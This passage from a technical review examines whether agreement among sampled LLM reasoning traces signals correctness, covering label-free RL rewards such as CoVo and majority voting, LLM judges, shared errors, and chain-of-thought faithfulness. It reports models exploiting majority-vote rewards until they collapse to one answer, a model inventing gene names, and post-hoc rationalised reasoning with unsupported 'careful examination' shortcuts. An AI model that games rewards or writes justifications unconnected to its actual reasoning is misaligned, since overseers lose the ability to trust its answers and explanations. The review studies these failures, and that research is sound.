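It groups the samples by final answer and gives every trace in a group the same reward. A careless trace therefore earns as much from this part of the reward as a careful one with the same answer. The simpler of two versions averages consistency minus volatility over the $G$ traces in the group. The other treats each trace as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. It adds the arrows and divides the length of the result by $G$:

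$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} \text{Con}_i\,\left[\cos(\text{Vol}_i),\ \sin(\text{Vol}_i)\right] \right\rVert$$

Zhang and colleagues prefer the vector version because outliers affect it less. They also state that, like the simpler version, it rises with consistency and falls with volatility, but the claim about volatility is not always true. If every trace in the group has the same volatility, all the arrows point the same way, so their lengths simply add. The reward then equals the mean consistency, whatever the volatility. A group of traces like the five-state example gets a reward of 0.6. If the rival-favouring states were 0 and 4 instead of 0 and 2, volatility would double to 0.8, but the reward would still be 0.6. The simpler version would fall from 0.2 to −0.2.

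Greater volatility can increase the vector reward. Two traces that each have a consistency of 0.6, with volatilities of 0.2 and 0.8, receive a reward of 0.6 × cos(0.3), or 0.573. If the steadier trace's volatility also rises to 0.8, the reward increases to 0.6.

This is because the reward formula in the paper's Appendix B depends only on differences in volatility between traces. The proof that the reward falls when a trace's volatility increases assumes that the trace is moving up and away from the rest of its group. If the trace instead starts below the group and moves towards it, the reward rises. The vector reward therefore penalises differences in volatility. The penalty is mild because volatility lies between 0 and 1, so these differences can never push the reward more than about 12% below mean consistency.

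CoVo also adds a curiosity bonus for steps to which the model assigned low probability, to keep the samples varied. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with an answer key. The majority-vote reward gives 1 to samples that match the most common answer and 0 to the rest.

| | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
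| Untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | 48.2% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| GRPO with an answer key | 51.8% | 67.4% | 78.2% |
| Majority-vote reward | 51.0% | 67.8% | 78.2% |
| CoVo | 51.2% | 68.2% | 78.4% |

CoVo roughly matched supervised training on these models, which all have fewer than 10 billion parameters. It also beat the majority-vote reward in all three columns, but only by one or two problems out of 500. Rewarding agreement on answers alone therefore produced most of the improvement.

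The test of separate components doesn't show what volatility contributes either. Without the curiosity bonus, Llama reached 51.6% with the vector reward and 50.8% with the simpler reward. The natural comparison would be a version that rewarded mean consistency alone.

### Rewarding endings that agree

A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question after faulty reasoning. In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used geometry problems to train a model that reads both images and text. Accuracy rose by 12.0 points with open-ended training questions, but by only 5.6 points with multiple-choice ones.

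Their remedy cuts the trace partway through, as prefix consistency does, and also adds slight random noise to the image before the model writes each new ending. If the endings give a set $\mathcal{A}$ of different answers to a question with $N$ options, the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{con}} = c\,\frac{N - |\mathcal{A}|}{N}$$

where $c$ sets its weight. With four options, endings that all agree earn $0.75c$, and endings that give two different answers earn $0.5c$. The formula ignores how often each answer occurs, so a split of seven to one costs as much as a split of four to four.

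The derivation assumes that each question has exactly one correct trace, and that a correct trace always leads to the correct option. Traces A and B contradict the first assumption. The second is an idealisation, because correct answers often did not return in Iwase and colleagues' experiments.

This reward also differs from CoVo by supplementing an answer key. A trace that reliably leads to a wrong option earns the full consistency reward but not the accuracy reward. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 7.7 points when the researchers added the consistency reward to one training algorithm, but by only 0.9 points when they added it to GRPO.

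### How agreement takes over

When a majority vote replaces the answer key, a model can earn a perfect reward by answering 0 to every question. Zhang and colleagues use this example to argue for looking at intermediate steps. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites earlier work in which this kind of collapse occurred. Prolonged training kept raising the reward while accuracy fell, and in the extreme case the model gave the same answer to every problem.

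The same reward can entrench a wrong answer to a single question. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse how this happens. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If one round of training were carried to its optimum, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

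Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 57 in half of the samples and 27 in 40% of them. With $\beta = 1$, three such rounds would raise 57 to 95% and reduce 27 to 4%, so the samples would agree almost perfectly on a wrong answer. Real updates shift the percentages in the same direction, but by less.

Their theorem also shows that, in the limit, the model keeps only the traces that lead to the original majority answer, and their probabilities relative to each other stay the same. In theory, then, this reward can make all the answers identical without making the traces that lead to them any more alike.

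The traces do become more alike, but training with an answer key has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between traces on mathematics problems was 0.892 before training, 0.911 after CoVo, 0.914 after majority-vote training and 0.938 after GRPO with an answer key. Whole-trace cosines are a crude measure, but these figures suggest that we can't tell from uniform traces alone whether training rewarded the right answers.

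CoVo's formulas do not rule out the answer 0 either. If training makes 0 the most probable answer after any text, every state favours 0, and traces that end in 0 have a consistency of 1. Once all samples answer 0, there is no other answer to compare it with. The curiosity bonus works against this, and Zhang and colleagues report that the accuracy of CoVo's rewards was more stable than that of majority-vote rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also cites reports that rewards based on whole traces improve stability, but cautions that consensus does not independently guarantee correctness.

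He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 problems using five label-free rewards, including majority voting and several measures of the model's certainty. Majority-vote training at first matched or exceeded training with an answer key, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly all the settings they tried eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

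He and colleagues classify CoVo with these methods but did not test it. Zhang and colleagues trained with CoVo for one pass over the data. Majority voting did not collapse within one pass either in He and colleagues' main comparison, so CoVo's results don't show whether it would collapse in longer training.

### Why many questions get the same answer

The stability of training also depends on the number of problems. Ding cites a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, while sets of 512 or more consistently led models to exploit the reward. Theories that consider one question at a time can't explain this, since they predict that the model will settle on its majority answer to each question.

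Ding's explanation is that questions share parameters. In a simplified model with two possible answers, let $z_i$ be the strength of the preference for one answer to question $i$, and $F(z_i)$ the average push that majority-vote training gives that preference. With $N$ questions, the preference changes at the rate

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the influence of a shared parameter on every question, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all questions. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows because each question receives a smaller share of the training. The second does not, because every question contributes to the shared parameter, which might be a general tendency to answer 0.

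If half of the questions lean each way, their effects cancel. But a small imbalance can grow before the answers settle. With three samples per question, it can grow as long as the preferred answers have probabilities below about 79%. Adding questions makes each answer settle more slowly, which gives the shared tendency more time to dominate.

Ding tested this in a small network. Removing the shared tendency prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. A bonus for variety in the answers across all questions also stopped the drift towards one answer, but the network then collapsed in another way that the questions shared, and its accuracy still suffered.

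*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes the more direct remedy of blocking the training signal on the final answer and adjusting only the reasoning before it. Its theoretical analysis shows that this prevents the model from collapsing to one answer for all questions. The reward is still the majority vote, though, so it can favour a popular wrong answer to a particular question.

### Keeping alternatives alive

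A bonus for rare answers can stop a single question from collapsing, if it is large enough and enters the calculation at the right point. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, give a sample the bonus $-c\log(n/G)$ if $n$ of the $G$ samples share its answer. Near collapse, $G-1$ samples agree and one differs. The majority has an advantage of 1 from the vote, and the rare answer has an advantage of $c\log(G-1)$ from the bonus. The rare answer therefore gains only if

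$$c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.51. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which is small when the group nearly agrees. If the bonus is added after that division, the vote's advantage has grown from 1 to about 3, so the threshold near collapse rises to 1.55.

They tested a bonus of 0.6 on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that half of the initial majority answers were wrong. Without the bonus, 66–79% of the problems that were not already near collapse had collapsed after 200 steps. Applying the bonus before the division reduced this to at most 2%, while applying it after the division resulted in 62–77%.

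| | Untrained | Majority-vote reward | With bonus before division |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample is correct | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 samples is correct | Not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate model picks a correct sample from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but eliminated nearly all of the improvement in single-sample accuracy. When a separate model chose the best of 32 samples, the untrained model did better than either trained version. Training on agreement made individual samples more accurate but removed correct alternatives that the separate model could have chosen.

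Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified model of one question, that a bonus treating all answers alike preserves their order of probability. Such a bonus can keep a correct minority answer available but cannot move it ahead of a more common wrong one. In this model, raising the temperature during training changes only the speed of collapse.

Correcting a wrong majority requires information beyond the votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to votes that pass a check, and reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which questions are worth labelling with true answers. He et al. had a model check its own solutions to tasks where checking is easier than solving, and it kept improving without the usual collapse.

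*Co-rewarding* (2025) instead rewards agreement between answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it. Training with this reward remained stable on three Qwen models where majority-vote training declined sharply. Rephrasing makes accidental agreement less likely, but a model that answered 0 to everything would also be rewarded.

Training on wrong votes may not make a model worse at everything. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward sample was usually wrong, and each time the model went on to solve two other problems that it had initially answered wrongly. However, they rewarded certainty rather than agreement with a majority vote, and two test problems are very few. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether errors in majority-vote rewards push a whole batch of questions in a common direction, and describes the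 conditions for successful label-free training as unsettled.

Variety among the samples is not enough to predict success either. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Llama models produced more varied outputs than Qwen models throughout training with an answer key, yet improved less on new questions. The models that generalised were those whose steps better supported their answers before training began. Rahman and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it concerns only the logic of the written text.

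## When answers, reasons and correctness come apart

Agreement between samples is hard to interpret because stable answers, stable steps and correct answers don't always occur together. A model can give the same answer with different stated reasons, and it can repeat a wrong answer in every sample. It can also reach a right answer by several valid routes that share almost no steps.

### Same verdict, different evidence

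Companies often use one language model, called a judge, to check the output of another. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested whether such judges give stable reasons as well as stable verdicts. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees. The same four models then answered yes/no questions about every text, such as whether a review had at most 200 words or a constructive tone, and wrote a short justification and a verdict for each question. All judges ran at temperature zero and repeated the work 90 times, in batches of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 runs.

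To compare justifications, Shergadwala's software extracted the main evidence from each one, either a number, a quotation or a simplified assertion. It then embedded these extracts and grouped nearly identical ones. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group. Average verdict agreement was above 99% for every type of question, but the reasons varied much more.

| Check | Stability of reasons over 90 runs |
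|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| Career statement keeps to its word limit | 30% |
| Career statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| Headline is a punchy slogan | 83% |
| Career statement names at least two listed skills | 92% |
| Review has at least two project examples | 96% |

Shergadwala concludes that stable verdicts can mask fragile reasoning. How far the figures support this depends on what counts as a different reason. The software used a strict threshold specifically to put "155" and "156" in separate groups. But a judge that counts 155 words in one run and 156 in another passes the review both times because the count is below 200. At least one count must be wrong, so the judge is bad at counting, but its reason for the verdict hasn't changed.

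Miscounting can change the verdict when a review is close to the word limit. If a judge's counts vary by ten words in either direction, a 150-word review always passes, but a 198-word review passes in some runs and fails in others. A more informative score would group two justifications together if swapping them could not change the verdict.

The subjective checks have a similar problem. If a career statement contains both "transform" and "lead", one run might cite "transform" to show that the statement is action-oriented and another might cite "lead", and both citations would be sound. Shergadwala also attributes much of the variation to the amount of evidence available to cite, and the most stable checks were the ones with few possible quotations. The strict threshold probably also treats some paraphrases as different, which would lower the subjective scores further.

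The number of runs also affects the score. For the 200-word check, stability fell from 33% with five runs to 19% with 90. Part of this drop is automatic, because the largest group must contain at least one justification, which is 20% of the total with five runs but only about 1% with 90.

High verdict agreement does not prove that a judge considered the text, because a judge that answered yes to everything would also have perfect verdict stability. Shergadwala raises the possibility that some justifications merely support a default yes.

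Some differences between reasons do change the answer. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same prediction in all three runs for 93.6% of 203 logic problems under the baseline condition. When the model first had to translate the premises into formal logic, and a second stage worked from that translation, the figure fell to 71.9%. The translations often differed in whether a premise applied to everything or only to something, which changed what followed from it. The stable baseline answers therefore probably did not rest on an equally stable formal reading of the premises, although splitting the task into two stages may itself have added some variation.

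### The same wrong answer every time

In *Derailer-Rerailer*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) divided questions into stable successes, stable failures and cases of unstable reasoning. Across three models, agreement between samples was often high on questions the models could solve, but there was also a notable peak of high agreement on questions they consistently got wrong. Their method saves computation by rechecking only questions with inconsistent answers, so it does not recheck stable failures.

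*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) provides a clear example of such failures. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on how gene activity differed between two conditions, and asked each model to select genes using rules such as a cut-off on the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected genes. The reference selection came from DESeq2, a standard statistical program. Riasat ran each prompt ten times and measured the overlap between gene lists with the Jaccard index.

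| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off, overlap with reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Relaxed cut-off, overlap with reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes, overlap with reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes, overlap between runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the borderline task, every model gave identical output in all ten runs, but only Gemini's matched the reference. If GPT-5.2's list and the reference each had 20 genes, an overlap of 0.14 means they shared five. In a separate ranking task, Claude listed 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and invented names recurred from run to run. Looking up the names in the table would expose this kind of error, but repeating the prompt would not.

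Stable answers to one prompt are also weak evidence that a model's answers will remain stable when the prompt changes slightly. Riasat compared two versions of a ranking task, one emphasising statistical significance and the other effect size. Gemini's two lists had an overlap of 0.08, or about three shared genes if each list had 20. The change in emphasis may justify some of this difference.

These results come from one dataset and concern selected genes, not chains of thought. Riasat also notes that an overlap of zero can mean an empty list. Ten empty lists would agree perfectly, so Claude may look stable partly because it repeatedly selected no genes.

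Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured the problem on a larger scale. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected 265,000 samples, 50 for each question they tested. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. GPT-4.1-mini had lower average agreement than GPT-4.1 (82% against 89%) but was slightly more accurate. Because the participants did not record exact model versions, Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. The larger model again showed more agreement, but the two models were equally accurate.

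Agreement was a much better sign of correctness when a stronger model took an easier test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 75 of 77 questions from the US law school admission test correctly, with or without a vote among five samples. The strongest models' few errors recurred in all five samples. GPT-5's unanimous answers on this test were therefore right about 97% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1's answers on GPQA when its samples strongly agreed. Interpreting agreement requires knowing how accurate the model is on questions of that kind, which can't be learned from the samples themselves.

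### Why samples share errors

Forty samples from one network responding to one prompt are not forty independent pieces of evidence. Each is drawn separately, but if the model is biased toward a wrong answer, every sample shares that bias, which can produce a wrong consensus on its own. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguishes this stable bias from any further dependence between samples.

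*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) gives a bound for the ideal case. If each of $K$ samples has an independent chance of at most $\delta$ of being wrong, and $\delta$ is below one half, then

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2K(1/2-\delta)^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.24$ and $K = 40$, the majority would be wrong less than 0.5% of the time.

Suppose a fifth of the questions in a two-option set mislead the model. It is right in only 20% of samples on those questions and 90% on the rest, so its average accuracy is 76%. With enough samples, a majority vote will almost always be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones, so the error rate settles at about 20% instead of falling towards zero.

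*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. Let $S$ stand for everything the samples share, including the model and the question, and let $p(S)$ be the chance that a sample is correct given $S$. As the number of samples grows,

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \to P\left[p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

Shared influences therefore limit voting only if they push accuracy below 50% on some questions. If the model had 60% accuracy on the misleading questions, voting would get those right too with enough samples.

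A common rule of thumb converts correlated samples into an equivalent number of independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives it as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. With $\rho = 0.3$, eight samples count as only 2.6. In the example with misleading questions, $\rho$ is about 0.43, so forty samples count as about 2.3. The formula describes how much the vote share fluctuates across questions. It cannot tell us whether more samples would eventually remove the errors, which depends on whether accuracy falls below one half on some questions.

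Repeated runs of a real model can be almost completely dependent on one another. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, where models voted on people's behalf, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for at least 99.3% of voters. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error for the worst-represented group. Shared errors can also have a specific cause. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) describes how Gemini counted the same thing twice when it appeared in two shots of a video. Such misreadings occurred in at least two of three runs, and the majority vote scored 77.4%, below the 78.5% of an ordinary single call.

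Varying the prompt may not help much. *Model Capability Dominates* reports an attempt to make errors in competition mathematics less alike by giving each sample a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Changing the prompt moved the score by at most about two points, while a larger and a smaller model differed by eight.

Different models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so training models separately does not make their errors independent. A vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5% and at least one model was correct on 98.4%. The gap between the vote and the best model overstates the harm from shared errors, because the vote also included weaker models.

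### Fewer errors, but more alike

If wrong answers scatter, disagreement is a useful warning sign. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether they do, using two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning switched on or off. Because the weights are the same in both modes, differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times per mode. If $n$ samples for a problem are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the collision index is

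$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The index is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. If three samples of the chair problem give 57 and one gives 42, three of the six pairs match, so the index is 0.5.

Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, with a median increase of 0.13. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, and the index still rose in all nine combinations that had enough such problems. This check matters because the reasoning mode gets fewer problems wrong, and those may be the ones with an especially tempting error.

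Reasoning also made errors less common, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out for voting. In both modes, a vote among eight samples on MATH-500 closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%.

These results weaken the idea that wrong reasoning is fragmented, at least for answers. When a reasoning model is wrong, its samples are more likely to agree than they would be without reasoning. Methods that detect errors by looking for disagreement can therefore miss the most stable ones. Althoubi cites a test by Tan and colleagues of semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that were the same in all 15 samples.

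### Several valid proofs

Differing steps can also indicate skill. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected human solutions to 80 competition problems and grouped them into 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. One problem is to find how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one out.

One solution starts from the fact that each eight-cube tower corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, with the unused cube on top. The number of towers is therefore

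$$\frac{9!}{2!\,3!\,4!} = 1260$$

Another solution splits the towers by the colour of the unused cube. There are 280 towers if it is red, 420 if it is blue and 560 if it is green, which again makes 1,260. Both proofs are valid, but they share no intermediate results, so they would score very low on step agreement.

Even solutions within one strategy can differ this much. GPT-5.4 started with all 6,561 ways to colour eight positions, subtracted those with too many cubes of one colour, and corrected for double counting. Yang and colleagues grouped this solution with the one that splits by unused colour, although the two share no intermediate numbers.

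Matching steps can be just as misleading. A model that overlooked the leftover cube and counted nine-cube towers would write the same formula as the first proof and get the same correct answer, 1,260, despite solving the wrong problem. The proof differs only in explaining why there are as many eight-cube towers as nine-cube towers.

Current models can find many of these alternatives. The four that Yang and colleagues tested, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 95–100% of the problems when asked for one solution. When asked for several, each model produced between 110 and 184 distinct valid strategies. Together, they found 50 that were missing from the human collection. Repeating the request on a subset of 20 problems raised the four models' combined total from 144 strategies in the first run to 167 after the second and 177 after the third.

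The prompt asked for different strategies, so these counts show what the models can do, not how often they would switch strategies unprompted. But they do show that a low step-agreement score needs a validity check before it can count as evidence of fragmented reasoning.

### Are larger models stable in output but not in process?

Şenol and colleagues state that larger models can be unstable in their reasoning process even when their outputs are consistent. They attribute this finding to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*. But the main measure in that work, G-Pass@k, uses only the correctness of final answers. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, it gives the chance that at least a share $\tau$ of $k$ randomly chosen samples are correct, averaged over questions:

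$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=\lceil \tau k\rceil}^{c} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

For example, if three of four samples are correct, the chance that two chosen at random are both correct is 0.5. The measure does not compare steps, and it depends on whether answers are correct as well as whether they agree. A model that always gave the wrong answer of 57 to the chair problem would be perfectly consistent but score 0.

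Liu and colleagues found that more parameters do not reliably make a model more stable. On their set of competition and exam problems, Qwen2.5-32B had a 28.6% chance of getting all 16 chosen samples right, compared with 29.0% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

They did look at the internal process in a smaller experiment on several questions. A score based on the model's internal activations rose and fell repeatedly during the traces of QwQ-32B, a model trained for long reasoning, but stayed fairly flat for Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ's answers were also more stable. This is their closest example of a model with stable output and a changeable process. However, the two models are the same size, and the changes occurred within a trace, not between samples.

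Outside evidence supports only the part of the claim about outputs. Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones gave more stable answers to paraphrased questions. In Şenol and colleagues' own results, traces do not appear to become less stable with size. Average similarity between traces was 0.89 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.88 and 0.82 for two models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. However, these models come from different families, and the similarity measure is coarse.

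The claim may still be true, but testing it would require models of several sizes from one family, questions where the samples reach the same answer, and a measure of step agreement with a suitable baseline.

### Stable scores can hide changing answers

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how stable benchmark results are across repeated runs. It used six tasks, ranging from number puzzles to writing sonnets, to test ten reasoning strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano and 12 models with a plain prompt. It ran each configuration 30 times. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its closest rival in 77% of paired runs, and the best model did so in 88%. Comparing single runs could therefore rank two systems in the wrong order. Results still varied at temperature zero.

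Potatmitis and colleagues then divided the variance in scores for individual questions among its possible sources. Differences between tasks, systems and questions accounted for most of it, and about a quarter remained unexplained. Shifts that affected a whole run accounted for only 1.2% in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models.

That unexplained quarter must include cases where a system gets a question right in one run and wrong in the next, because the other terms can't capture such changes. The total score can stay the same even when many answers change. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right in each of two runs may have answered the same 50 correctly both times, or the two runs may share only 20 correct answers. *ReasonBENCH* does not separate out the variance within individual problems, and its main measures are scores and costs, so it can't show how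 much of the variation comes from different reasoning.

One experiment does connect unstable steps to unstable results. Some strategies search through partial solutions and use a model to rate them. For the number puzzle Game of 24, Potatmitis and colleagues replaced those ratings with an exact check. Average scores rose and the spread between runs narrowed, so errors in judging intermediate steps had caused some of the variation. Clearer prompts raised average scores without reducing the spread, and higher reasoning effort did not reliably improve either.

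Majority voting had the most run-to-run noise of the ten strategies, even though combining samples should normally reduce noise. This is possibly because some tasks, such as writing sonnets or code, have no short answer to vote on.

### Reading the combinations

| What the samples look like | What a reader can infer | What remains to check |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, same steps | The model has a stable written route | Whether the route is correct |
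| Same answer, different steps | The answer does not depend on one particular wording or written route | Whether each route is valid, and whether exchanging the differing steps would change the answer |
| Same answer, known to be wrong | The samples share an error that more sampling is unlikely to remove | Where the error comes from, such as a misreading or a false belief |
| Different answers, same steps until late | The samples share a method and diverge at an identifiable point | Which version of the diverging step is right |
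| Different answers, different steps | The model has no settled approach to the question as worded | Whether the question is ambiguous, and whether any route is valid |

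## Whether agreement shows that the written reasoning is the real reasoning

If a model gives the same reasons in forty samples, those reasons may be what led it to the answer, or they may be a standard justification that it writes regardless of how it reached the answer.

Agreement could be evidence of faithfulness because most answers can be justified in many ways. If a model reached the answer of 27 chairs first and generated a derivation afterwards, the derivation could follow trace A's route, trace B's route or a less sensible one, so the invented reasons should vary between samples. A real process that runs the same way every time should produce the same steps in every trace.

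This argument is stronger when invented reasons recur less often. Suppose a trace is equally likely to be faithful or invented, and a step from a faithful trace reappears in a new sample 90% of the time. If steps from invented traces reappear 30% of the time, seeing a step reappear raises the probability that the trace is faithful from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If they reappear 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 53%.

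The argument against a link is that invented reasons can also agree across samples, since the same network produces them. If a fixed bias leads the model to the same answer each time, every sample has the same conclusion to justify, and the most probable justification is also the same. Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the 1 is probably one such justification.

Disagreement doesn't imply unfaithfulness either. Traces A and B could each accurately record how the model reached 27 that time, because samples that diverge can involve different computations. Step agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness, and at most it changes the probability that a trace is faithful.

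### The same answer to opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such fixed biases in ordinary questions. They asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Exactly one answer should be Yes, but models sometimes answered Yes to both or No to both, giving a plausible argument each time. The paper first appeared in March 2025, and the figures here come from the 2026 version.

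The test used 4,834 such pairs about matters like release dates and locations, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards Yes or No by at least five points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

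With ten responses to each of the two questions, an accuracy gap of at least 50 points means that at least 15 of the 20 responses gave the same word. The test therefore detects high agreement on questions where a consistent reasoner would split its answers evenly.

| Model | Share of pairs that were unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
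| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Ambiguous wording also affects the rates. Before Arcuschin and colleagues tightened their filters, the rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6%, and they estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. This remaining ambiguity could explain much of the lowest rates, but not the 13.49% rate.

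In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered No in 198 of 200 samples, and the trace shown correctly places India in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered No in 126 of 200 samples. The trace shown for this question instead treats "south of" as having no practical meaning for places on different continents.

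Someone who sampled only the first question would see 99% agreement on a correct answer, backed by sound geography. They would have no reason to suspect from those samples that the model might drop the hemisphere argument when that argument pointed to Yes. The evidence for this comes from a second prompt, so sampling one prompt repeatedly cannot provide it.

Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern implicit post-hoc rationalisation, but they acknowledge another possible explanation. Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reach a different answer through the reasoning it writes. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved only changed facts, such as two release dates for one film, so differences in recall could explain them. Another 18% kept the same facts but changed the argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers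 also found that a model's internal representations partly encoded the bias before it began to reason.

In their work on proofs, they measured more directly whether unfaithful reasoning recurs. They checked correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, for steps that were clearly illogical but presented as sound. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, although the trace contains no such examination.

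Of the new traces generated for problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained a shortcut, against a baseline of 18.8%. Unfaithful reasoning therefore tends to recur on the same problems rather than appearing at random. The 65% counts any shortcut, though, so it doesn't establish that the same false step returned. Some problems may be hard enough to provoke many kinds of shortcuts.

### What faithfulness tests measure

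Most tests of faithfulness change a prompt or a trace and check whether the answer changes. One test inserts words into the question, and the explanation counts as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the new words. Another inserts a mistake into the trace, and the trace counts as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and don't examine the process that produced the answer. A model could use different internal pathways to answer and to explain, and still produce an answer and an explanation that agree. On this view, passing the tests is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

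They also ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely from test to test. That would be surprising if all the tests measured the same property.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, comes a little closer to measuring how the model reaches its answer. It uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each input token contributes to an output by adding the token to many selections of the other tokens and averaging the change in the output. CC-SHAP computes these contributions for the answer and for the explanation, then compares them. If "lend" strongly affected the answer to the chair problem but hardly affected the explanation, the score would be low. They still describe CC-SHAP as a measure of consistency, because two different computations can rely on the same words.

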